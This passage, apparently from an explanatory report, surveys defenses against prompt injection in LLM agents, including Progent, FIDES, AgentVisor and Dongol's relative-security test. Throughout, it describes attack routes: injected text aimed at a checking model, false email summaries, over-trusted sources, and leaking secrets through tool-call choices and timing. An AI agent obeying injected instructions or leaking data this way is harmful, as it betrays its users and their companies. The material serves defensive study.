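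Progent, DRIFT and ROPE outperformed filters most when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. They let through at most 11 percent of these attacks on the models reported, while three filters let through 46 to 54 percent on GPT-4o-mini. In many of these tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so the agent could not carry out the document's legitimate requests either.

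*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a small test with a better-informed attacker. The defense Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written against Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single hand-made attack on a weak model. According to the paper, nobody has tested these designs as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested filters.

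Some newer designs give the decision back to a model. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check whether each proposed call suits the assistant's role, serves the user's request, and has arguments that match what the user asked for. The checking model never sees the raw email or web page. In tests with fixed, hand-written attacks, this cut the attack success rate to 0.65 percent on average and lowered task completion by only 1.45 percent. But the checking model does read the call's arguments, which an attacker may be able to influence. An attacker who knew the design could try to make the assistant copy a message for the checking model into the body of an email it is writing. Ying and colleagues did not test this. A program that compares labels would be immune to such a message because it doesn't interpret the text.

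### Harm that the guarantees allow

None of these designs guarantees that what the agent writes is true. Costa and colleagues note that an email can make a quarantined model return an empty summary without breaking FIDES's policy. A thief could do more with a false summary. For example, if the office assistant's email summary included a false claim that a colleague had already confirmed the supplier's new address by phone, an employee might type the address into the record herself, and the software would correctly label it as written by an employee. The company can reduce this risk by marking which statements in a summary come from outside, but employees still have to heed the marking.

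A policy can also permit too much. Dongol describes an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Strict non-interference would forbid this, because what an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. Developers therefore make exceptions, which security researchers call declassification. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) values these because they make the necessary exceptions explicit and open to audit. But someone has to write them for each task, and Dongol proposes a comparison that avoids this. Take a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same software but never obeys untrusted text. Let D(agent) be the set of pairs of secret values that an attacker can tell apart by what he observes. The agent is relatively secure if

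D(agent) ⊆ D(reference).

An injected instruction to send the calendar passes this test, since the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. An instruction to include a password reset code fails, because no meeting request would have produced one. The test thus detects only the harm that injection adds. It doesn't protect a user who never wanted strangers to see her calendar, because an attacker who has read the policy would ask for a meeting instead.

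A wrong label undermines every later check, because any value computed from the mislabelled data inherits the mistake. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Systems also usually trust whatever the user enters, including text pasted from an attacker's page. If an office assistant trusts email from certain senders, its labels are only as reliable as the mail system's check on who sent each message. An attacker who knows how a company assigns labels will look for a source that is trusted too much, like the group chats in OpenClaw.

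Information can also leak through what an agent does, even if it never copies a secret into a message. FIDES prevents direct copying, but an attacker can still draw inferences from the order or choice of tool calls. If an agent fetches a public web page only when an account balance is above a certain amount, the page's owner learns something about the balance from the visit. Each visible yes-or-no choice can reveal up to one bit. A random code of 16 letters and digits holds 16 × log₂ 62 ≈ 95 bits, so 96 choices could reveal it. Dongol shows that timing can leak information too, since an attacker who sees a reply sent one step early may learn whether a secret matches the text the user approved.

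Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would practically forbid an agent to take any action outsiders can observe after it has read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that leaks through an agent's choices can be made efficient, and offers a stricter guarantee that covers them. The right choice depends on how much harm a leak would do. An office assistant that reveals whether an invoice has arrived does little harm, but an agent with access to passwords may need the stricter guarantee, even if it can then do less.

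Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads are the hardest to protect. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks this way, including 44 percent of the banking tasks but only 5 percent of the office tasks. Restricted answers help when a developer can list the possible steps in advance, as with the four categories of mail, but not when the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks many such tasks on purpose. Dongol leaves out agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan fixed in advance there is no reference agent to compare them with. Many popular agents are of this kind, including coding agents that decide what to do next from what they have just read.

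An attacker who knows the policy can look for harmful actions that it allows. The rebuilt office assistant lets outsiders' text fill in summaries, delivery dates and the list of notices that an employee must check. A thief might change a delivery date so that a truck arrives when nobody is there, or bury his false notice among fifty others. If the assistant can update suppliers' phone numbers from email, he could change a supplier's number and then answer the confirmation call himself. The company can use the same policy to find these attacks first by checking, for each permitted action, what would happen if a thief chose every value that the policy lets an outsider supply.
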